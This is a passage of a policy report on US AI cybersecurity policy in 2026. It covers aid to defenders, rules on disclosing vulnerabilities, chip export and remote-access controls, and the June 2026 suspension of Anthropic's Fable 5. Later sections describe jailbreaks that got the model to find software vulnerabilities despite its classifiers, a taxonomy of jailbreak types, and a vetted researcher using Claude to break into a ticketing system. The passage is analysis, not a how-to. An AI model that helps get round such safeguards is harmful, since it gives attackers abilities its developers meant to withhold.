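Ferren says the White House turned towards restriction in June because of reports that unauthorised people had got access to restricted models and that users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones. Members of Congress went further in July. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to slow or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm.

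Ferren would accept some misuse in return for wide access. He compares AI tools to open-source software and to bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Both reveal weaknesses to attackers but make software safer over time. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, argues that restrictions will become less effective as open-weight models improve, because attackers will download a Chinese model instead.

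Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument. When the company investigated the break-in, the safeguards on commercial American models blocked its requests because the requests resembled an attacker's. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse the attack.

Aspen Digital also points to security researchers who say they have reproduced some of Mythos Preview's discoveries by giving weaker models a good harness, the software that connects a model to tools, files and a record of its earlier work. But finding a flaw is easier than writing an exploit for it, and Kimi K3 wrote no full exploits for the Chrome flaws. Restricting the strongest American models therefore still denies some attackers a skill they cannot get elsewhere. The restrictions hurt defenders less, since they can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit. This favours giving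 ordinary defenders good models quickly while reserving the most dangerous abilities for vetted users, at least until open-weight models can write such exploits too.

### What defenders would get

CSIS, Ferren and Aspen Digital all want the government to do more for organisations that cannot protect themselves. Their priorities differ:

| | CSIS | Ferren | Aspen Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Congress should require or reward searches for flaws and repairs | Test neglected industrial control systems and open-source software | Set up a council under CISA to distribute AI tools |
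| Funding | Federal money for utilities, small businesses and open-source projects | Federal money when developers can no longer afford to subsidise access | Use existing government bodies and local support networks |
| Compute | Pay for academics' computing time to evaluate models | Help pay for access to models | Train people to use the compute defenders already have |
| Faster repair | Share patches, lend experts and raise standards for federal software purchases | Coordinate the work of AI developers | Provide staff to confirm and rank flaws, with tested ways of working |

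Ferren focuses on defenders' access to AI. He expects companies such as Anthropic to have trouble justifying free or cheap models for defenders once they have shareholders to satisfy. He also wants official benchmarks for AI security tools, so that hospitals and banks do not have to rely on sellers' claims.

Aspen Digital thinks the main shortage is of people who can repair flaws once they are found. It cites results that Anthropic published on 22 May from its early-access programme, Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 of them as serious and reported about 530 to the software's maintainers. The maintainers, who are volunteers and small teams, had patched 75, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

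That is about 14 per cent of the reported flaws. The share is low partly because many reports were probably recent, but Anthropic did not release the underlying data. Even so, a subsidy that only paid for more searching for flaws would mostly lengthen the queue. None of the three proposes a public supply of computing power for hospitals or utilities, which would need staff to use it anyway.

CSIS has the broadest plan and the clearest way to enforce it. It wants companies in Project Glasswing and other industry groups to help agencies write security requirements for software. Six months later, the government would apply those requirements to everything that it and its contractors buy. Companies that want federal business would then have to improve products that many other customers also use. The risk is that companies would help write the rules for their own products. Google's charitable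 arm, Google.org, funded CSIS's study, and Google employees commented on it.

The plan's weaker part is its dependence on Congress. The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors with different rules, and no agency is responsible for hardening all of them. CSIS proposes that Congress fund the sectors that lag behind. That money would probably help more than any other measure here with the old equipment in water companies and hospitals, which better models alone cannot fix.

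### Whether to report a flaw or keep it

The administration also wants to carry out more cyberattacks. In its March strategy, it promised to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and to give private companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* says that earlier administrations kept largely quiet about their offensive abilities. Agencies need unrepaired flaws to break into foreign networks, but the June order created a clearinghouse to get flaws repaired.

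The NSA both collects foreign intelligence and protects national security systems. Under the June order, it also decides which models are covered, can examine them before other users do, and helps run the clearinghouse. The order does not specify what agencies must do with flaws they find during a review.

The government has weighed for years whether to disclose the software flaws it finds or keep them secret. In 2017 the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies compare a flaw's value for intelligence with the danger to users. The process predates AI models that can find hundreds of flaws in one program within weeks.

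CSIS recommends that agencies report every flaw they find in pre-release reviews rather than keep any secret. It reasons that a Chinese model could find the same flaws within a few months, so the United States should use its lead to make repairs. The strength of this argument depends on how long repairs take. If they take four months on average, defenders need about 9.2 months to fix 90 per cent of systems. If China is 11 months from a model that can find the flaw, an agency could keep it secret for less than two months and still leave defenders enough time to reach 90 per cent. If China is only seven months away, defenders would miss that target even if the agency reported the flaw immediately.

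By contrast, if users update a browser within two weeks on average, 90 per cent of them have the patch after about five weeks, so an agency could use a flaw in it for more than nine months and still report it in time. This assumes nobody else finds the flaw first and the agency would give up a useful flaw on schedule. Keeping a flaw secret is therefore most dangerous in old industrial equipment, where repairs are slowest.

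The CSIS rule would also leave a large gap because it covers only flaws found in reviews, while NSPM-11 gives the security services wide access to the same models for their own work. An analyst could find a flaw the day after a review ended and keep it secret. A stricter rule would cover every flaw in software that American hospitals, utilities or banks depend on, however an agency found it. Agencies would lose some access to foreign networks as a result.

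### What the government had done by December 2026

The agencies carried out much of the June order, at least formally. CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that tells civilian agencies which flaws to fix first. They must consider whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether an attack can run automatically and how much control it would give the attacker. On 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, the administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. Aspen Digital reports that Gold Eagle uses an existing platform for reporting flaws, but that the public does not know how it will check patches or help organisations that cannot afford to install them.

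CISA's position is uncertain. The June order made it responsible for getting tools to hospitals, banks and utilities. But the agency had already suffered deep cuts by March, according to *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026). In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible part in the White House's new AI task force.

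On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, as the Associated Press reported at the time. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies and the task force met on 3 December to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

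- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways;
- by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for these controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The accord could prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face if the auditors get enough access and the companies act on the auditors' findings, but it does not require anyone to repair a water company's network.

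A day before that meeting, CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director warned industry about risks to cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. American AI companies had recently made discoveries that weaken some of the methods in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, but urged industry to speed up its upgrades. They did not name the affected methods or set a timetable. The companies told the government about the discoveries before any known attack, which is how an early lead is supposed to help defenders.

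There is much more evidence of activity than of better defences. The best-documented success is the repair of flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla carried out with Anthropic's model. The median time to fully fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue of those known to be exploited has risen from 32 days to 43, according to Aspen Digital. Those figures date from the summer at the latest, too early to show any effect of the June order. But 43 days is still a bad starting point, because attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within a day on average.

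If the order is working, that median should fall in 2027, particularly at hospitals, utilities and local governments. CSIS has proposed that a new federally funded research centre publish quarterly breach figures, which would let the public check whether fewer attacks succeed.

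## Export controls on chips and on remote access to them

The United States uses chip controls to prolong its lead by denying Chinese developers the compute they need to catch up. BIS has tightened the rules repeatedly since October 2022, usually after companies found a legal way round the previous version. For years the biggest loophole was that a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026. Reuters has since reported delays at two Chinese developers, but better defences against distillation explain part of the delays, and the rule is too new to have affected many finished models.

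### What the rules measure

BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, so multiplying the number of operations by the length gives roughly the same total processing performance (TPP) for both lengths. Nvidia's H100 carries out about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of almost 16,000. The main export-control threshold is 4,800.

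Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without that limit, a company could have bought many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and combined them.

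BIS says these rules aim to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The controls therefore also cover chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory. The December 2024 rule added eight entries to the Commerce Control List, for memory, machines and related software and technology (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad, which made it harder for China to order the same equipment from factories in other countries.

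Since 2023, BIS has required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company operates. Alibaba cannot avoid the rule by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

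The Biden administration's last chip rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, extended license requirements to the whole world in January 2025. It divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could import chips fairly freely, China and other embargoed countries remained shut out, and most other countries received a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

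The quotas would have restricted renting indirectly, because a country with fewer chips has fewer to rent out. But they would also have restricted countries that had nothing to do with China. American companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also said it would write a replacement, which took 18 months.

In the meantime, exporters were unsure which of the older restrictions still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May that they needed licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that this requirement was older than the diffusion rule and so survived its suspension. But the guidance did not close the rental gap. It allowed genuine data-centre operators who otherwise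 followed the rules to keep using the chips they had.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

While those rules were unsettled, the administration made it easier to sell some chips to China directly. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below the October 2023 thresholds. It calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has fast memory, which makes it useful for inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and in August it began to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

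The H200 is a far more powerful chip, with the same processor as the H100 and larger, faster memory. In its January 2026 rule, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Federal Register and a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) list conditions for a licence, including these:

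- American customers must have enough of the chip, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States.
- A third party in the United States must test the chips.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

Under the second condition, China could buy up to 500,000 H200s if American customers bought a million. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so this would add about 11 per cent to the 4.6 million H100 equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have at the end of 2026. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the American lead would shrink by about half a month (12 × ln 1.11 / ln 13). The effect on training could be larger, because some of China's existing compute is poorly suited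 to training.

To protect its own chip industry, Beijing then told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200, according to 80,000 Hours. In the January rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so ByteDance might have had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia.

### Ways round the rules

Smugglers buy restricted chips under false pretences and ship them to China through other countries. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, a smuggling network replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. It moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips.

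American prosecutors have also brought charges over a much larger operation, involving about $2.5 billion of servers. If every server reached China and each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, China would have received about 62,000 chips. That is equivalent to 1 to 3 per cent of China's compute, depending on the chips' generation, so smuggling on this scale would matter a great deal to one developer but much less to the country as a whole.

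Intermediaries are harder to police because each step of the transaction may look lawful. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia and drew American scrutiny over its links to China. A company like this can import chips in its own name and use them to serve Chinese customers without the chips ever entering China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Trump administration officials disagreed over how to deal with Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware links the tightening of the rules in November to the controversy over the company.

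Most Chinese companies that used chips abroad rented them. In one example from 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 to use about 300 Nvidia servers they had rented there. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each engineer brought a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. Larger companies made longer-term arrangements. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented compute, however, is in Malaysia and Singapore.

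The demand showed up in trade figures. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but a customer who could legally use a chip in Malaysia had little reason to smuggle it.

Chinese companies also bought chips that the rules did not cover. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits and used them for AI, although such cards are sold mainly for games and design.

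### Why renting was not an export

Export law developed to control things that cross borders, such as a machine, a blueprint or a copy of a program. A customer who rents a chip sends data to it and gets results back, but the chip stays where it is. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reasoned in a January 2009 advisory opinion on shared and cloud computing that the supplier did not ship any goods, software or technology to the user, so no export license was needed. It reaffirmed this position in 2014.

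This made sense when customers rented computers mostly for ordinary office and scientific work. It made much less sense once the main use of restricted chips was training models, because a customer could download the finished weights without ever having the chip.

The October 2023 rule made the position less clear. It covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether a chip in a Malaysian company's data centre was for the Malaysian owner or the Chinese customer renting it. BIS now maintains that the wording always covered Chinese customers, and that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review article mocks the claim that the rule had this meaning all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deals significant but contestable.

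WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. That weakens the agency's claim that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals.

An opinion column in the Hindustan Times argues that Washington let Chinese customers rent chips as a deliberate trade-off. According to the column, renting drew them away from Chinese chipmakers and might have let American intelligence look at data passing through friendly countries. The column offers no evidence that officials planned it this way. Renting did give Washington an advantage, though, because it could cut off a rented chip much more easily than one that had already reached China.

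### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of compute. That is about 750 H100s, at almost 16,000 TPP each. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Business Times article that carries the Reuters report on delays, gives the same figure. VOA's figure of about 330 is for the same limit, counted in more advanced chips. If the 300 servers in Malaysia had the usual eight chips each, and these were H100s, the four engineers were using about three times as much compute as the rule now allows without a licence.

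The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local banks and now wants to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence for the change of use. The requirement also applies to access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Before selling to a data centre, an exporter should obtain the operator's records of how it checks who owns its customers. If the operator refuses, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

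BIS adds together the compute at "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Counting only linked sites together may leave a gap, because a developer could rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could use them to serve customers or to run many of the separate attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

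Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence even when no Chinese customer is involved, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt, though exporters must report these shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for transactions that involve only certain approved companies. The rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, and replaces the worldwide quotas with checks on particular customers and countries.

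The rule also covers foreign factories that make chips to order. They must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has narrowed the ways of doing so. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through an obscure design firm, but it also affects firms with no connection to China. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

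Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days to get a licence. VOA reports that BIS confirmed the deadline of 17 February 2027 in guidance on 1 December and will decide each case individually. An operator that continues without a licence risks losing access to future American exports. That is a serious threat to a company that wants Nvidia's next chips, but less serious for one content to rent out the chips it already has.

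Nvidia had already tried a weaker measure in early November, when it told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If an operator with 10,000 H100s applied that share to its chips, Chinese customers could still use 4,900 of them, more than six times the government's threshold. The same article reports that Nvidia's B300, one of its newest chips, was in a data centre used by China Telecom.

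### Bills in Congress

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would give BIS explicit authority over access through cloud services. In mid-November WilmerHale still described it as a proposal. The November rule has achieved part of the bill's purpose, but a law would make BIS's authority much harder to dispute and would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than a regulation.

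Members of Congress have also proposed requiring advanced chips to report where they are. One method times how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres:

maximum distance ≈ 200 km per ms × reply time / 2

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, since network congestion can also cause delays. But if a chip supposedly in Singapore never replies quickly, the operator has reason to investigate. This tracking could expose smuggling but would not detect renting, because a rented chip stays at the location its owner reported.

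Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The bill is a response to decisions the administration made on its own, such as the H200 approval. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that lawmakers were advancing new export control bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

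### What the controls have changed

The most direct evidence that the controls have an effect comes from a change in enforcement in 2025. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. This suggests the permits disrupted the trade, but Chinese companies did not necessarily lose 80 per cent of the compute, because they could rent the same kinds of server in those countries.

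Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI developers call a shortage of compute one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the impact of receiving controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic wants tighter controls and chose the quotations, but the executives were not speaking for it, and a company that depends on investors has little to gain from publicizing a weakness.

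American rules are only one cause of Chinese developers' chip shortage. American companies are short of chips too, and Amazon says it will be unable to meet customers' demand this year or next. Chinese developers also have less money than their American competitors, and Beijing's instruction to hold off on buying the H200 kept them from getting some chips that American rules allowed.

The delays to Z.ai's and Moonshot's next models also have more than one cause. The Business Times reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule a week after the new rule took effect. That is too soon for the rule to explain the whole delay, and a source attributed part of it to safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, a smaller update built on an existing model, in late November.

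Moonshot is more exposed because it mostly trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next, Kimi K4, would be due in about January 2027. A person familiar with the company estimates that it could slip by roughly six months. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Safeguards against distillation have also slowed Moonshot, which has reportedly switched from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Google's and Meta's.

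These accounts come from anonymous sources, but some market events support them. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries for which licences are now needed. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Asian data centres have spare capacity.

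Idle chips in Asia are good evidence that some Chinese demand has disappeared or gone elsewhere. They also complicate a claim by supporters of the controls, such as 80,000 Hours, that chips denied to China are not wasted, since someone else buys them. That is probably true of chips still in the factory, but a chip already in Malaysia may stay unused for months while its owner looks for customers willing to keep their data there.

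The measured lag shows no clear change so far. Chinese models are six or seven months behind, about the average since 2023, although the United States has had chip controls throughout that period. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because American companies also bought far more chips during those years, which should have widened the gap, while distillation and rented compute helped to close it. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the United States might be 12 to 18 months ahead if Chinese companies did not distil its models. His figure is another estimate from an interested party, and it illustrates how much the apparent effect of chip controls depends on assumptions about distillation.

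A fair test would compare developers that lost similar amounts of access to American models but different amounts of compute. The November rule nearly allows this comparison. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, whereas other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2027, the loss of rented compute is a likely reason. The comparison will be imperfect because Alibaba has large stocks of its own chips and the developers distilled to different extents.

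### How long a rule takes to affect models

A ban on chip sales leaves a country with the chips it already has. Suppose American compute doubles every year and Chinese compute stops growing, so that the ratio between them also doubles every year. If American effective compute grows 13-fold a year, each doubling of the ratio adds 3.2 months to the backward-looking lag. Even a perfect ban on new chips would therefore take almost two years to add six months to the American lead, and a leaky ban would take longer.

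Cutting off rented chips works faster because it takes away compute that developers are already using, but its effect is still delayed. Existing operators have until 17 February to obtain permission, and in the meantime developers can finish training runs or move them elsewhere. A model whose main training is already complete needs only a few more months of work. The rule mainly affects models that would have begun training in early 2027, and testers can't measure those until their developers release them, probably in the second half of that year.

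Companies sometimes react before a rule requires anything, as Moonshot did with the Indonesian deal. They also keep using chips they bought before a rule took effect. DeepSeek's technical report says it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on H800s, one of the versions with slower connections Nvidia had made for China. BIS did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was a poor test of the tightened rule. The Hindustan Times column cites the Reuters report as evidence that controls slowed Chinese progress within weeks. That is plausible for distillation, which developers use late in training, but it is too early to tell for the loss of compute.

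Because of this delay, a government that judges a rule after six months may abandon it before it affects any models. The delay also means that supporters of a failed rule can say for a year or more that the results have not arrived yet. BIS could reduce the problem by publishing how much rented compute its licence decisions affect, which it would know long before anyone could test the resulting models.

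### Denying chips or selling them

Supporters of denying China access to chips argue that compute is the one important input in which China is far behind, so Washington should not help it catch up. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

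Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened access further. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that ratio gives a lead of about 11 months (12 × ln 11 / ln 13) if Chinese developers get no help from distillation. Chip controls alone would therefore probably not produce the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. That would also require either effective measures against distillation or a lead that starts to compound.

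The main argument for selling chips to China, made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is that sales keep Chinese developers using American technology. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips have to do a lot of work to change supplier, so Washington could later threaten to cut them off. Sales also fund American research and take orders away from Huawei. President Trump defended the sale of less advanced chips on the day BIS announced the November rule, saying, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News.

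Nvidia would profit from the policy it recommends, but that does not make its argument wrong. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sales to China are needed to fund research. As long as American customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, a sale to China mostly replaces another sale that would also fund the research. Revenue from China would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

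The argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States is stronger for some chips than for others. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 suggests that it sees this danger and will keep its industry from relying on American goodwill if it can. But Chinese companies bought a million graphics cards in the same year, so many of them still want Nvidia's products. Renting out access to chips also created dependence, without handing over any hardware, and the November rule uses up some of that leverage.

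Chinese factories currently lack advanced machines and memory more than they lack customers, so extra orders for Huawei do not produce many extra chips. Denying American chips therefore leaves Chinese developers with less compute now and helps Chinese chipmakers only slightly. Over several years it could help chipmakers more, because guaranteed customers help them finance new factories and improve their software. Kyle Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term but thinks losing American chips could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

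This makes controls on chipmaking machines and memory especially important if the United States refuses to sell China finished chips. If the controls hold, Chinese chipmakers cannot easily turn their new orders into enough chips to replace the American ones. If China gets around them by buying foreign machines or building its own, the refusal will have gained the United States only a few years while giving Chinese chipmakers a larger home market.

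## Controls on who may use American frontier models

Chip controls leave Chinese developers with less compute, but they do not stop Chinese developers or hackers from using American models over the internet. American companies already refuse Chinese customers and reserve some abilities for people they trust. In June 2026 the government went much further and required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. The order lasted 18 days, and public evidence suggests it hurt American companies and defenders more than it hurt China.

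### What each control can do

Developers choose the first three controls in this table themselves. The government imposes the other two.

| Control | What it denies a rival | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | The newest abilities, and a new model to distil, for weeks or months | Prevent theft of the weights or the release of a similar model by someone else |
| Blocking by country | Open use at normal prices | Stop people who buy through a reseller or hide their location |
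| Identity checks | Large numbers of anonymous accounts | Catch a genuine customer who passes the answers on |
| Licence for weights | A legal copy of the model to run on its own chips | Affect people who use the model online, or recall weights already published |
| Licence for use | All lawful use | Work unless the developer knows who its users are |

Country blocks are the weakest of these controls, because users can get around them with fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic linked to Chinese developers. A stricter identity check would have made those accounts harder to open, but a reseller with real customers could still have passed along the developers' requests.

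Identity checks can also give trusted users more access than everyone else. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security researchers do work that its models might otherwise refuse. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became A National Security Liability*, citing Wired, describes how one approved researcher, Ian Carroll, used Claude Opus 4.7 to break into the system of Front Gate Tickets, which sells tickets for most big American music festivals. He could have issued himself free tickets or exposed customer records, but he reported the flaw, and the company fixed it within 24 hours. A thief could have used the same abilities just as well, so the program's success depended on Anthropic having chosen an honest researcher.

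### Project Glasswing and staged access

Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the best-known example of staged access. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so it first gave the model to about 50 organisations. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the first users as trusted cybersecurity companies, major technology companies and the American government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners. The programme later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

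Choosing large technology companies made sense for defence, because a repair to a widely used browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it. But a water company that runs unusual or outdated control software gains little from a more secure browser. Most hospitals, utilities and small businesses were outside the programme, as were Chinese and Russian companies.

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions to widen access without giving everyone its dangerous abilities. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

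The most important of Fable 5's safeguards were classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoyed some users, but it meant that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak, or method of getting round safeguards:

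- a minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin but does not reach anything harmful;
- a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability;
- a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

OpenAI also gives access to its models in stages. Its limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), and nobody has published the criteria for approving customers. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

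### The order of 12 June

The government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, so it had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

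At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before making either model available in any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. It threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date.

In export law, a foreign person is an organisation incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a French company in Paris, an Indian engineer on a work visa in California, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also required a licence for use outside the United States, so it covered even an American citizen living in Beijing who used the model there for private purposes.

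Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could probably have blocked foreign internet addresses in that time, but an address does not show a user's nationality. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

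### Two accounts of the danger

The government gave no public explanation at the time, and the letter did not describe a specific threat. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the government's case by saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

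Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the researchers' findings. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known. The American government and Britain's AISI had both helped test the safeguards before release, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

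Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If these results are right, Chinese hackers could get everything in the report from a Chinese model, even with Fable 5 withdrawn.

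The tests do not fully settle the dispute, because a technique that works on easy flaws might also work on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos models, but it was defending its own product. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the danger was overstated. The government has published no evidence that the danger was greater than Anthropic says.

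The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. This made the order look like retaliation to some observers. Rasser replies that the motive matters less than the lack of a trusted procedure, because even a sound technical case should not depend on one company's claims against another's.

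### How the order ended

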